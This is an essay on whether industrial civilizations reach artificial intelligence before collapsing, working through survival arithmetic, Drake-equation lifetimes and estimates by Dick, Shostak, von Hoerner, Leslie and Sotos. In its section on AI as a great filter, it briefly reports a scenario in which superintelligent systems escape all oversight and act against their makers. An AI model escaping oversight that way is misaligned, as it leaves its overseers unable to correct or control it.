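# Do most technological civilizations reach artificial intelligence before they collapse?

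## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

Astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have long asked how many technological civilizations arise in the galaxy and how long they last. A narrower question is whether most civilizations that industrialize build artificial intelligence (AI) before a catastrophe stops them. Humanity, the only known industrial civilization, began to industrialize roughly 250 years ago and has since built both the computer and the hydrogen bomb.

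Since nobody has observed a second civilization, the case for answering yes cannot rest on a count. It rests on a comparison between a length of time and a yearly risk:

1. A civilization that industrializes reaches AI within a few centuries, unless something stops it.
2. The risk of collapse in any one year of that period is low.
3. Therefore most civilizations that industrialize reach AI.

The "few centuries" are the interval, or exposure window, between a civilization's industrialization and its arrival at AI, during which a catastrophe could stop it. AI arrival is the point at which machines can continue technological development without their makers. A pre-AI collapse is a catastrophe before that point that stops technological development, temporarily or permanently. A terminal collapse is one after which no later society on the planet reaches AI.

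Several astronomers have estimated how soon machine intelligence follows earlier technology. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute said in a talk reported by Live Science that any society that invents radio will have invented its machine successors "within a few centuries". Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, allowed a few hundred years, perhaps a few thousand, from the first electronic computers. Radio and computers came a century or more after the first factories, so the interval from industrialization to AI is longer than either figure. The astrophysicists Rees and Livio see little disagreement that machines will surpass human abilities, but a good deal about whether this will take decades or centuries. All of these views extrapolate from one planet. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, goes further and explicitly assumes that any existing extraterrestrial intelligences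 have already been through a comparable transition.

The claim about risk is harder to assess because "low" is vague without a number. A 1 percent annual risk of collapse sounds low, but it makes collapse very likely over two or three centuries.

### From a yearly risk to a chance of survival

If a thousand civilizations start the interval and each has a 1% chance of collapse every year, about ten collapse in the first year. In the second year the same 1% applies to the remaining 990, so slightly fewer than ten collapse. After 70 years about half are left, and after 250 years about 81. Adding up 250 yearly risks of 1% would give an impossible probability of 250%, because the sum keeps applying the risk to civilizations that have already collapsed.

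Using the hazard rate, written h, avoids that mistake. It is the chance per year that a civilization collapses, given that it has survived so far. Engineers apply the same quantity to machine parts, and IEEE's *Hazard Function* notes that they call it the failure rate.

If the chance of collapse in a year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through two years is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T. This is exact so long as p stays the same. A simpler form comes from rewriting the product as e^(T × ln(1 − p)), where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm, and then using the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, proves the approximation and gives a check: for p = 0.001 the logarithm is −0.0010005. So

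(1 − p)^T ≈ e^(−hT)

with h in place of p, since the two nearly coincide at low values. Even at 1% a year for 250 years the error is trivial: the exact product is 8.1% and the exponential gives 8.2%.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over an interval, and the chance of surviving the interval is e^(−H). *Key Functions in Survival Analysis*, a set of lecture notes, ranks this relation among the most important in the subject. With a constant hazard rate, H is h times T, so 0.3% a year for 250 years gives 0.75, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.75), or 47%. H is not a probability and can exceed 1. Only the total hazard affects the chance of survival, so the order of good and bad years doesn't matter. A civilization that spends 240 years at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and one decade at 5.1% a year also accumulates 0.75 and has the same 47% chance.

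### How much risk "most" can bear

The table gives the share of civilizations that avoid collapse over intervals of three lengths, if the yearly risk is constant and the same for all of them.

| Yearly risk of collapse | 200 years | 250 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 90% | 88% | 86% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 82% | 78% | 74% |
| 0.2% (1 in 500) | 67% | 61% | 55% |
| 0.3% (1 in 333) | 55% | 47% | 41% |
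| 0.5% (1 in 200) | 37% | 29% | 22% |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The answer changes from "most" to "few" at a yearly risk between 0.2% and 0.5%. This break-even risk is the constant yearly risk, h, at which half of civilizations survive an interval of T years. Setting e^(−hT) equal to one half and taking logarithms gives hT = ln 2, or about 0.69, so h is about 0.69 / T. The break-even risk is 0.35% a year for an interval of 200 years, 0.28% for 250 years, and 0.23% for 300 years.

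So most civilizations would get through at all three lengths if the risk of collapse were 1 in 500 a year. At 1 in 100 a year, half would be gone after 69 years, and most would not get through at any of the three lengths. The conclusion therefore depends on a difference that sounds minor, between an annual risk of 0.2% and one of 1%.

The same formula shows how much risk each person who holds the weapons can pose within the limit. Sotos splits the yearly risk into E, the number of actors able to end civilization, and P, the yearly chance that each will do so, and finds a median survival time of about 0.7 / (E × P). For present-day Earth, Sotos sets E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. With a 250-year interval, each leader could pose a risk of about 1 in 720 a year before the chance of surviving the interval fell below 50%.

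Published collapse rates imply 250-year survival odds both above and below one half. Dick cites the philosopher John Leslie's 1996 estimate that civilization has a 70% chance of lasting five more centuries. Spread evenly, that is a 0.07% risk of collapse each year, and 84% of civilizations would survive 250 years. Kipping (2021), in *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, uses as an example a rate of 0.2% a year, which another author had derived from the Doomsday Argument. That argument infers how long humanity will probably last from its place in its own history. At that rate, 61% would survive. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures for Earth and drew a random number each year to decide whether an outside shock caused collapse. Where they set the risk above zero, it ranged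 from 0.05% to 0.5% a year, which gives between 88% and 29% survival over 250 years. None of these rates was measured, since Leslie's is a judgement, the Doomsday figure depends on a disputed kind of inference, and Blanco and colleagues chose theirs to suit the stories behind their scenarios.

Natural disasters account for little of the collapse risk that the argument allows. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Over 250 years that comes to less than 2%. The risk of collapse could be higher, because an asteroid or a volcano could wreck industry without killing everyone. Still, if planets elsewhere resemble Earth and most civilizations collapse within 250 years, the cause is probably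 dangers they created themselves.

### Two simplifications

If the yearly risk of collapse is constant, an old civilization is as likely to collapse in the next year as a young one. Kipping, Frank and Scharf make this assumption in *Contact Inequality* (2020) because it is simple. They concede that the risk could instead fall as a society learns how to survive, or rise as its growing technology makes it more dangerous to itself. In support of the assumption, they note that the lifespans of biological families in the fossil record roughly match what a constant risk would produce. The lifetimes of past human civilizations, which average 336 years, also roughly match, though they warn that the sample of civilizations is biased and unrepresentative.

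That mean corresponds to a risk of 0.3% a year, at which just under half of civilizations would survive 250 years. This figure does not settle the question, because the fall of one society among many is not a collapse in the sense that matters here. As Dick had already pointed out, individual civilizations have risen and fallen, while terrestrial civilization as a whole has kept going for five thousand years.

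The table also assumes that every civilization needs the same number of years to reach AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model a different transition, from early humans to a species capable of science, without a fixed interval. If the transition is a single lucky event with a constant yearly chance θ, and extinction has a constant yearly chance μ, then the transition comes first with probability θ / (θ + μ). If AI arrives in the same way, with an average wait of 250 years, θ is 0.4% a year. The break-even risk rises from 0.28% to 0.4%, and at a risk of 1% a year the share that arrive is 29% instead of 8%, because some civilizations reach AI early and spend less time at risk. But AI does not look like a single lucky event, since it needs chips, power grids and mathematics first. When a transition takes many steps in sequence, the result moves back towards that of the fixed interval, so the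 table is probably closer to the truth, though a little too pessimistic.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The share of civilizations that reach AI depends on how risk varies among them as well as on the average risk. Suppose half of civilizations face a collapse risk of 0.05% a year and half face 1%. If AI takes 250 years to develop, 88% of the first group and 8% of the second survive to reach it, or 48% overall. Using the average risk of 0.525% in the formula would give 27%. The share also includes civilizations that collapse, rebuild and reach AI on a later attempt, but the table leaves these out.

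A given civilization's chance of reaching artificial intelligence depends on its own risk of collapse and on how much of the interval it has already survived. No civilization in the mixed population just described has a 48% chance. A civilization with a 0.3% risk of collapse each year has a 47% chance at the start of a 250-year interval, but an 86% chance once it has survived the first 200 years. So a person could reasonably think that most civilizations fail and that ours will probably succeed.

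Whether a civilization survives its own AI is a separate question. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) presents AI as a threat to every technical civilization, but its scenarios differ in whether the civilization reaches AI before it collapses. In one, rival groups put AI in charge of weapons before it is superintelligent and set off a nuclear war that destroys both biological and artificial intelligence. If machines could not yet carry technology forward alone, that war counts as a pre-AI collapse, even though AI helped cause it. In another, superintelligent systems escape all oversight and act against their makers' interests. A civilization that ends this way still counts as having reached AI before it collapsed.

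### The Drake equation and the three positions

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake proposed estimating the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate at which they appear by their mean lifetime, L. The rate is the product of six factors, from the rate of star formation to the share of intelligent species that develop technology.

Drake defined L as the number of years a civilization keeps trying to communicate, but *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) notes that most people now take it to mean the time until self-destruction. The two can differ widely. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that a civilization can also become undetectable by changing its technology. Here L is the mean lifetime of a technological civilization, whether or not anyone could detect it.

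Comparing L with the interval gives only a rough idea of whether most civilizations reach AI. Dick makes this comparison when he argues that machine intelligence will not prevail in the universe if L is less than a few hundred years. Under a constant risk h, L is a mean equal to 1 / h, as Kipping shows, and a few long-lived civilizations pull it well above the median. If L is 250 years, only 37% of civilizations last that long; for half of them to do so, L must be about 360 years. The gap between mean and median can be much larger if risk drops after AI arrives. For example, if only one civilization in ten survives to reach AI, and it lasts a million years, L is at least 100,000 years.

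A separate factor for the step to AI avoids this. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, adds such a factor to the Drake equation and assumes that building AI is as selective a filter as developing interstellar communication, with a pass rate between 1 in 100 and 1. If the pass rate is read as the chance of surviving 250 years, that range corresponds to a constant risk of zero to 1.8% a year, which is too wide to show whether most civilizations get through. Species that survive but never build AI also count as failing the filter. The hazard argument is an attempt to calculate the pass rate from the interval and the risk instead of assuming it.

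There are three views of the outcome. The first is that most civilizations reach AI before they collapse. Dick's hypothesis of a postbiological universe, where most intelligence is artificial, depends on this. The second is that most destroy themselves first. This view led the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, once a leading advocate of SETI, to renounce the search. The third is that collapse is common but rarely final. In simulations by Blanco and colleagues, societies fall, lie dormant for decades and then rebuild.

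## The case that most civilizations reach AI first

The fullest statement of this view is still Dick's 2003 paper, although survival was not its main subject. Dick, a historian of science, wanted to show that most intelligence in the universe is artificial, and the argument depended on civilizations lasting long enough to build it. Dick thought SETI researchers had been inconsistent because they expected extraterrestrials to be far older than humans but kept looking for beings much like humans with more advanced radio technology.

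### Dick's three premises

The argument has three premises:

1. The oldest extraterrestrial civilizations could be several billion years old.
2. A technological civilization lasts more than 100 years, and probably much longer.
3. In the long run cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces something beyond biological intelligence.

Astronomy supports the first premise. The oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence needs another five billion years to evolve, as it roughly did on Earth, the first civilizations could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago. They would have had that long to develop AI, but these dates don't show whether any survived to do so.

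For the third premise, Dick relies on what he calls the Intelligence Principle, which holds that a society that can improve its intelligence will do so. Knowledge brings advantage, so a society that holds back risks losing out to those that don't. One objection is that a society might refuse to build its own replacement. Dick cites Francis Fukuyama, who wanted governments to regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature, and replies that such restraints may weaken over the centuries. This reply is stronger for a planet of rival states than for one with a single government, where no competitor would profit from breaking a ban. According to The Daily Beast, the astronomer Caleb Scharf considers a machine era possible but not inevitable. Dick also concedes that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution, so we can only extrapolate from current trends.

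Survival comes in with the second premise. Dick sorts civilizations by their lifetime, L:

| L in years | Stage of cultural evolution | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Biological | Civilizations are scarce but near our level; radio searches could work |
| 100 to 1,000 | Hybrid of machine and biology | Hybrid techniques |
| Over 1,000 | Postbiological | Advanced AI; direct radio contact is unlikely |

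Dick's condition that L must exceed a few hundred years applies to this table, because a civilization needs that long to conceive, design, build and launch intelligent machines. One that dies sooner has collapsed before reaching AI, so the condition tests whether civilizations survive long enough. The "more than 100" years in Dick's second premise is too short to establish that they do, since a civilization could last 150 years and still die before it has intelligent machines. The argument therefore depends on the premise's further claim that civilizations last "probably much longer".

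Dick's L starts with the first electronic computers, so the table would exclude any civilization that ruined itself in its steam age.

### From radio to AI in a few centuries

Other writers focus on how quickly AI follows earlier inventions. Shostak (2009), in *What ET Will Look Like and Why We Should Care*, argued that a species develops synthetic intelligence shortly after it invents communication technology, so searches aimed at habitable planets may be chasing "very short-lived prey". An interview excerpted in Gizmodo's *If We Ever Meet Aliens, They'll Probably Be Robots* gives the most specific figures: fifty years from radio to computers, then probably another fifty to a hundred from computers to AI. The first figure is rounded up from Earth's own history, since Shostak dates radio to about 1900 and the computer to 1945.

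*Electronic E.T.* (Wall, 2016) describes a talk in which Shostak allowed that AI might not arrive until 2100, 2150 or even 2250, and added, "It doesn't matter." The delay doesn't matter for deciding where to point a telescope, because a biological phase of 150 or 350 years is very short compared with the billions of years that machines might last. But it can matter a good deal for whether a civilization survives long enough to build AI. Counting from the first factories, a civilization must survive about 270 years if AI arrives in 2045 and about 475 if it arrives in 2250. At a yearly risk of 0.07%, the delay lowers the share of survivors from 83% to 72%, which is still a large majority. At 0.3%, it lowers the share from 44% to 24%.

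The philosopher Susan Schneider calls the same pattern the "short window observation", meaning that a society that can transmit radio signals is probably close to upgrading its own biology. In Nautilus in 2016, she suggested that the change from biological to postbiological may take only a few hundred years, judging from "the only example we have". Her category is a little broader than AI, because it includes a species that engineered its own brain tissue until it was superintelligent, which many people wouldn't call an AI.

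Schneider also gives reasons to expect the change. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. A machine mind can be copied, backed up and sent through space. These are good reasons to think that machines would overtake brains once built, but they are not evidence about whether civilizations survive long enough to build them.

The astronomer Martin Rees reaches a similar view by comparing how long organic and inorganic intelligence might last. In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), he wrote that human technological civilization is centuries old and that inorganic intelligence might overtake humans in one or two more centuries. It would then continue evolving for billions of years, so a search would be very unlikely to find an alien intelligence during its "brief sliver of time" in organic form. Rees and Mario Livio later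 suggested in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that human-level organic intelligence may be "just a brief phase" wherever it occurs.

Shostak's figures support a stronger argument for survival than he makes. On Earth the computer and the atomic bomb arrived in the same decade. If that is typical, and if AI follows the computer by fifty to a hundred years, then civilizations spend at most a century able to destroy themselves but without AI. For half of them to fail in that time, the yearly risk would have to average 0.7% over a century, or 1.4% over fifty years. These rates are high, at two to five times the break-even risk for a 250-year interval. The argument assumes that the industrial decades before the bomb are nearly free of danger.

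### Most intelligence and most civilizations

Dick concludes that only one civilization in a million is biological. This figure is the ratio of about a thousand years of biological civilization to about a billion years of machine civilization, so it is right only if every civilization passes from the first to the second.

If only one in a thousand civilizations reaches AI, each civilization contributes, on average, at most a thousand biological years and a million machine years (a thousandth of a billion). Machine civilizations would still make up 99.9% of those existing at any given time. The two kinds would be equally common only if the success rate fell to one in a million.

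So nearly all intelligence could be artificial even if nearly all civilizations destroy themselves. Dick treats L, the lifetime of a civilization, as roughly the same for all of them, which makes his hypothesis depend on most of them surviving. If lifetimes vary, it doesn't, because the small fraction that survive for a very long time can outnumber all the young civilizations.

The other writers' conclusions can be read the same way. In *Looking for E.T.?*, a news report on his work, Shostak suggests that the galaxy may be a "winner take all" contest in which the first machines dominate everything after them, so only one civilization would need to succeed. Schneider (2015), in *Alien minds*, expects the most sophisticated civilizations to be postbiological, and in UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders 'Alien Minds' for NASA* (2015) she stresses that she claims this only for the most advanced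 ones. Rees and Livio predict what a successful search would find. All of them could be correct even if most civilizations failed before they reached AI. Using their work to support the claim about most civilizations therefore requires a separate estimate of how many survive long enough to reach AI.

### Who argues for survival

Only Dick tries to supply it. Shostak's claim covers "any society that invents radio" and makes no allowance for societies that destroy themselves before reaching AI. Schneider does make survival a condition. She told UConn Today that older civilizations might be vastly smarter than humans "insofar as they survived their technological maturity", but she does not say how many did.

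Rees and Livio's Scientific American essay begins with the idea of a great filter, an obstacle that nearly all life fails to pass. They grant that if the filter lies ahead of us, most advanced civilizations may eventually cease to exist. They then offer their own explanation for why we have not detected other civilizations, but they don't argue that the filter isn't ahead of us. In a 2003 book, Rees gave civilization a 50-50 chance of surviving the present century. That implies a risk of collapse of about 0.7% a year, and at that rate only 17% of civilizations would survive 250 years. Evidently, someone can hold the brief-phase view and still think a civilization's chances of survival are low.

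Dick concedes that humanity is the only data point, and that it shows only that L is at least 100 years. Beyond that, the choice of a value depends on optimism or pessimism. Carl Sagan and Frank Drake generally assumed around a million years, and even some pessimists accepted 10,000. Dick considers natural disasters a more serious problem for civilization than human-made ones, and thinks they could limit L to tens of millions of years unless a civilization learns to overcome them. By his own figures, though, they are a minor danger over a few centuries. An impact large enough to bring down civilization might happen once in 300,000 years, which is a chance of less than 0.1% over 250 years. Dick also thinks total destruction is unlikely even in a nuclear war, a claim that concerns civilization's ability to recover as well as to survive.

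He also rejects the common argument for short lifetimes based on the fall of past civilizations. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) still uses it, noting that even the most advanced civilizations in history have rarely lasted more than a millennium and asking why societies with space telescopes should do better. If "rarely" means one in twenty and the risk of collapse is constant, that risk is 0.3% a year, and 47% of civilizations would survive 250 years. The 336-year average lifetime of past civilizations gives a similar figure.

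Dick's answer, that terrestrial civilization as a whole has outlasted all these falls, is fairly strong. If the risk of collapse were constant and above 0.06% a year, civilization would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting five thousand years unbroken. At 0.06%, 86% of civilizations would survive a 250-year interval. But for almost all of those five thousand years, nobody could have destroyed more than a region, so Rome could fall while China survived. That record is weak evidence about a planet with hydrogen bombs and a single connected economy.

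### Leslie's 70 percent

Dick cites only one overall estimate, from John Leslie, who surveyed the possible catastrophes and gave civilization a 70% chance of lasting five more centuries. If the risk is constant, it is about 0.07% a year, and the chance of surviving half that period, 250 years, is the square root of 0.7, or 84%. If industrial civilizations typically faced this risk and took 250 years to develop AI, about five in six would reach it. Leslie also believed that a civilization that survived the five centuries could last millions of years.

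Leslie's 70%, however, is the chance that the human race avoids extinction. *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review of Leslie's book by the engineer Ronald Bracewell, quotes the passage, which puts that chance at "perhaps as high as" 70%. Leslie would count a war that left a hundred million farmers and no factories for the rest of history as survival, but here it counts as a terminal collapse. So 0.07% a year is only a lower limit on the risk of terminal collapse.

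The break-even annual risk over 250 years is 0.28%, about four times Leslie's rate. Most civilizations therefore still reach AI if collapses of every kind, including extinctions, are less than about four times as frequent as extinctions alone. That margin is small, because Leslie's list of dangers includes nuclear war, pollution and disease, and it is easier to see how each of these could wreck an industrial society than how it could kill everyone.

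The number is also less firm than it appears from a single citation. Leslie put the risk of extinction within five centuries at 40% in *The end is nigh* (1996), a month before the book came out. He had started at about 5% and raised it because of the doomsday argument. Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, reports from private correspondence that Leslie's figure was 5% before the doomsday argument and 30% after it. It went no higher because Leslie thought the universe might be indeterministic to a significant extent. Bracewell complained that Leslie never combined the separate dangers into a yearly risk, as an actuary would, and told readers only what he felt inclined to say.

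Most of the 30% risk therefore comes from a disputed inference about our place in history. The survey of actual dangers accounts for the 5%, which Leslie called a "guesstimate".

### How much a short interval proves

If the yearly risk stays the same, a shorter interval between the first factories and AI improves a civilization's chance of survival. Halving the interval replaces that chance with its square root, so 25% becomes 50% and 9% becomes 30%. But no interval is short enough to ensure that most civilizations survive at every level of risk. At 1% a year, AI would have to arrive within 69 years of the first factories. Faster progress may also raise the yearly risk, because a civilization that invents everything twice as fast gets its weapons sooner as well as its computers. If the yearly risk doubles while the interval halves, the chance of survival stays the same.

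Also, no one knows whether the interval is short elsewhere, and even on Earth the transition was unfinished when Shostak, Schneider and Rees wrote.

Supporters of this view can reply that the exact length of the interval matters little if the yearly risk is low. The table shows the share of civilizations that would survive intervals of up to 2,000 years, using three estimates that Leslie gave at different times for the risk of extinction within five centuries.

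| Interval | 5% in 500 years | 30% in 500 years | 40% in 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 years | 97% | 84% | 77% |
| 500 years | 95% | 70% | 60% |
| 1,000 years | 90% | 49% | 36% |
| 2,000 years | 81% | 24% | 13% |

At the rate Dick cites, the interval could last about 970 years, nearly four times 250 years, before half of civilizations failed. The reply is good for the intervals Shostak and Rees have in mind, but it does not cover the few thousand years that Dick allowed as an outside possibility.

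The same fourfold margin has to cover every error in the estimate. If the interval is twice as long as on Earth and collapses are twice as frequent as extinctions, only 49% of civilizations survive, which is no longer a majority. With Leslie's original 5%, the margin is about 27-fold, enough to absorb both errors several times over. Supporters of this position would therefore have a stronger case if they rejected the doomsday argument and defended the 5% than if they quoted the 70%.

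## The case that most civilizations destroy themselves first

The opposing view is as old as the Drake equation. In *The search for signals from other civilizations* (1961), Sebastian von Hoerner, a German radio astronomer who took part in Drake's first search for signals, asked how long a civilization would have to wait for a reply from its neighbours. He suggested that the wait might outlast "the longevity of the technical state of mind". His reason, quoted in Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" IX*, was that science and technology owe most of their progress to "the fight for supremacy and the desire for an easy life". Unless a civilization controls both drives in time, he argued, the first leads to total destruction and the second to biological or mental degeneration.

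If that is right, self-destruction is not just bad luck, because the drives a species needs to industrialize also endanger it as soon as it does. Von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, extended the claim to other planets, arguing that any species that comes to dominate its world must have inherited a strong urge to fight for supremacy. He added that people have always united against a common enemy, families into tribes and kingdoms into nations, but that a whole planet has no outside enemy.

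The argument has a gap, because a species could dominate others through cooperation and still be fairly peaceful among its own members. Other civilizations might also settle their national conflicts and form a planetary government before anyone invents weapons of mass destruction, as Sagan (1963) imagined in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*.

### Four fates and a misleading average

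Von Hoerner's 1961 paper put numbers on the possible fates of a technical civilization. The last column multiplies each probability by its lifetime.

| Fate | Probability | Lifetime | Years added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life on the planet | 5% | 100 years | 5 |
| Destruction of higher life only | 60% | 30 years | 18 |
| Physical or mental degeneration | 15% | 30,000 years | 4,500 |
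| Loss of interest in science and technology | 20% | 10,000 years | 2,000 |

The total is 6,523 years, which von Hoerner rounded to 6,500. A civilization with that mean lifetime and a constant risk of collapse would have a 96% chance of lasting 250 years, but in von Hoerner's table 65% of civilizations are gone within a century. (If the figure in each row is treated as a mean lifetime under a constant risk, 61% are gone after 100 years and 65% after 250.) Nearly all of the 6,523-year mean comes from the minority of civilizations that last for millennia, while those that destroy themselves add only 23 years.

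Von Hoerner's numbers support the view that most civilizations fail before they reach AI. He seems to count a civilization's lifetime from when it can signal to other stars, well after its first factories, but this hardly changes the result. Even if AI came only fifty years after radio, most of the 60% in the second row would already be dead.

Sagan called von Hoerner's estimates very pessimistic and preferred a mean of about ten million years. He reached that figure by considering two extremes, in which a civilization either destroys itself within a century of becoming able to communicate or learns to live with itself and lasts more than a hundred million years. He thought it reasonable that at least a few per cent would last that long. If 10% last a hundred million years and the rest destroy themselves within a century, the mean is about ten million years. Sagan did not say that most civilizations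 fail so early, but his mean allows it. The two astronomers' means differ by a factor of about 1,500, but both are compatible with most civilizations ending early.

A long mean lifetime is also compatible with good odds of reaching AI. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) describes a simulation of ten million lifetimes with a median of about 800 years. About 1% exceeded a million years, which is enough to raise the mean above 10,000. At least half of the simulated civilizations would last long enough to reach AI if that took 250 years.

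Von Hoerner based none of his probabilities on data. *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (von Hoerner, 1973) raised the assumed lifetime of the technical state to 100,000 years, which he called "just a free guess". The table presents a coherent pessimistic picture, but it gives no independent reason to believe that 65% of civilizations fail.

### Failing before contact and failing before AI

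Many of the people who expected self-destruction were trying to explain why astronomers hear nothing, an explanation that works even if civilizations take thousands of years to die. According to *The Drake Equation at 60*, von Hoerner and two other early supporters of SETI, John Billingham and Barney Oliver, thought that as many as 99% of civilizations would destroy themselves long before they could make contact with Earth. That estimate doesn't show whether most would collapse before reaching AI, because the destruction could be slow. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, for example, 78% of civilizations would still exist after 250 years, and it would take about 4,600 years for 99% to disappear.

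Models of the whole galaxy use even longer periods. *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2020) gives intelligent life a fixed chance of annihilating itself in each million-year step, but does not estimate that chance. Even if it were 99%, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 217,000, and 99.9% of civilizations would last 250 years. Self-destruction can stop most civilizations from reaching AI only if the risk is concentrated in their first few centuries. Von Hoerner's later work on nuclear war gives a reason to expect the risk to be highest then.

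### The arms race as a repeated gamble

The reason came from the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Two nuclear powers can keep the peace if each could still strike back after being attacked, which depends on their weapons. Weapons become obsolete after perhaps seven years. The next generation may make the balance less stable, and even if it doesn't, the changeover is dangerous because one side may briefly think it safer to strike first. Von Hoerner mentions a computer study in which both missile defences and missiles with several warheads made the balance less stable.

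If q is the chance of a nuclear war in each seven-year cycle, the chance of a war within t years is

1 − (1 − q)^(t/7)

This is the survival formula again, with a weapons cycle in place of a year. The table includes three of the values von Hoerner tried and a lower one.

| Chance of war per cycle | War becomes likelier than not after | No war in 100 years | No war in 250 years |
|---|---|---|---|
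| 2% | 240 years | 75% | 49% |
| 5% | 95 years | 48% | 16% |
| 10% | 46 years | 22% | 2% |
| 20% | 22 years | 4% | under 0.1% |

The risk starts with nuclear weapons rather than industrialization, so the 100-year column is probably the better guide. If AI arrives a century after nuclear weapons, most civilizations have a war first when q is above 4.7%. If it takes only fifty years, the threshold is 9.2%. Von Hoerner used 10% as an example, which implied 46 years, and thought that humanity probably had much less time than that.

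But a nuclear war does not necessarily cause a collapse in the sense used here. If only one war in three stops a civilization's technological development, and q is 5%, the share of civilizations that avoid collapse for 100 years rises from 48% to 78%. Over 250 years, the share is just over half. Von Hoerner pointed out that the world's arsenals held the equivalent of ten tons of TNT for every person alive, but he did not estimate how many wars a technical society could survive.

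Von Hoerner's record on overpopulation is another reason for caution. He expected every emerging civilization to face three crises: overpopulation, self-destruction and, some thousands of years later, genetic degeneration. He thought the first made the second more likely, because an overcrowded planet would be more likely to use its bombs. He fitted a curve to two thousand years of population data, and it reached infinity in 2026. He knew that something would break the trend before then, either "with great effort" or with great suffering, and he argued that voluntary birth control would fail. In 2026 there are a little over eight billion people, and the growth rate has fallen from 2% a year to less than 1%, largely because couples chose to have fewer children. Arms races may not end so easily, but a trend he considered common to all civilizations began to reverse within his lifetime on Earth,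 the only planet where he could check it.

### When individuals can do it

Nuclear arsenals belong to a few governments. A more recent version of the argument concerns technology that would give private individuals the same destructive power, above all the ability to engineer diseases.

Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, modeled the extreme case of this idea, in which everyone has the technology. In Sotos's summary, the model starts with ten billion people, and the population grows by 2% a year. Each person has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of releasing a biological agent, and each release kills half the population on average. Cooper counted a civilization as extinct when fewer than 4,000 people were left. The mean time to extinction was 8,000 years.

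If the risk of collapse were constant and civilizations lasted 8,000 years on average, 97% would survive a 250-year interval. Under Cooper's assumptions, however, ten billion people, each with a one in ten million chance of attacking in a given year, would carry out about a thousand attacks in the first year. Even if only one attack a year succeeded, and each success halved the population, about ten million people would be left after ten years. Attacks would become rarer as the population shrank. At about 300,000 people, an attack would happen roughly once in 33 years, about the time the population needs to double. Industrial society would therefore be gone within a decade or so, and only a small remnant would live through most of the 8,000 years.

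Taken literally, the model implies that almost no civilization that gets this technology before AI survives long enough to build AI. But its assumptions are much too harsh for present-day Earth. They imply about 800 attacks a year from eight billion people, hardly any of whom know how to engineer a pathogen.

### Sotos's model

John Sotos, a physician, generalized Cooper's work by counting only the actors who can end civilization, a number he called E. Each must be able to make or obtain a weapon and deliver it on a large enough scale. If each actor has a yearly chance P of using the weapon, and the actors decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). EP therefore serves as the hazard rate, h, and doubling the number of actors raises the risk as much as doubling each one's chance of acting.

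Sotos looked for a realistic value of E in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. A search for work on "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015 found about 585,000 publications by more than 1.5 million named authors. About 180,000 of these authors had written five or more. Sotos treats them as a pool of people who could exploit a dangerous genetic technique if someone discovered one. He grants that far fewer were engineering artificial organisms at the time, and that some authors appear under more than one name.

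He then works through two cases. In the first, a few innovations in biotechnology raise E to 10,000, and P is one in ten million. In the second, hospitals around the world employ a million people who write custom viruses to treat cancer, and P is one in a billion. EP is 0.001 in both cases, so the risk is 0.1% a year and the median lifetime is about 700 years.

Sotos was trying to explain the silence of the galaxy, and a constant risk explains it well. After 80 median lifetimes, or about 56,000 years, only one civilization in 10^24 is left. The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars, so even if every star had produced a civilization, about one would remain. Sotos therefore proposes biotechnology as the great filter.

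But if the risk is 0.1% a year, 78% of civilizations survive the first 250 years. Sotos's filter can therefore prevent nearly all interstellar colonization and still let most civilizations build AI. He argues that biotechnology comes before colonization because curing disease is easier than crossing space, and more attractive to most individuals. He gives no similar reason for biotechnology to come before AI. On Earth the two have developed side by side, and genetic engineering dates only from the 1970s. If AI arrives fifty years after dangerous biotechnology, a risk of 0.1% a year destroys only 5% of civilizations before they build AI.

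Most civilizations fail only if EP exceeds the break-even risk. The table divides that risk among the actors for three lengths of exposure, giving each actor's yearly chance of ending civilization. If that chance were any higher, more than half of civilizations would fail.

| Actors able to end civilization (E) | 50 years | 100 years | 250 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 144 | 1 in 289 | 1 in 721 |
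| 10,000 | 1 in 720,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 3.6 million |
| 180,000 | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 26 million | 1 in 65 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 72 million | 1 in 144 million | 1 in 361 million |

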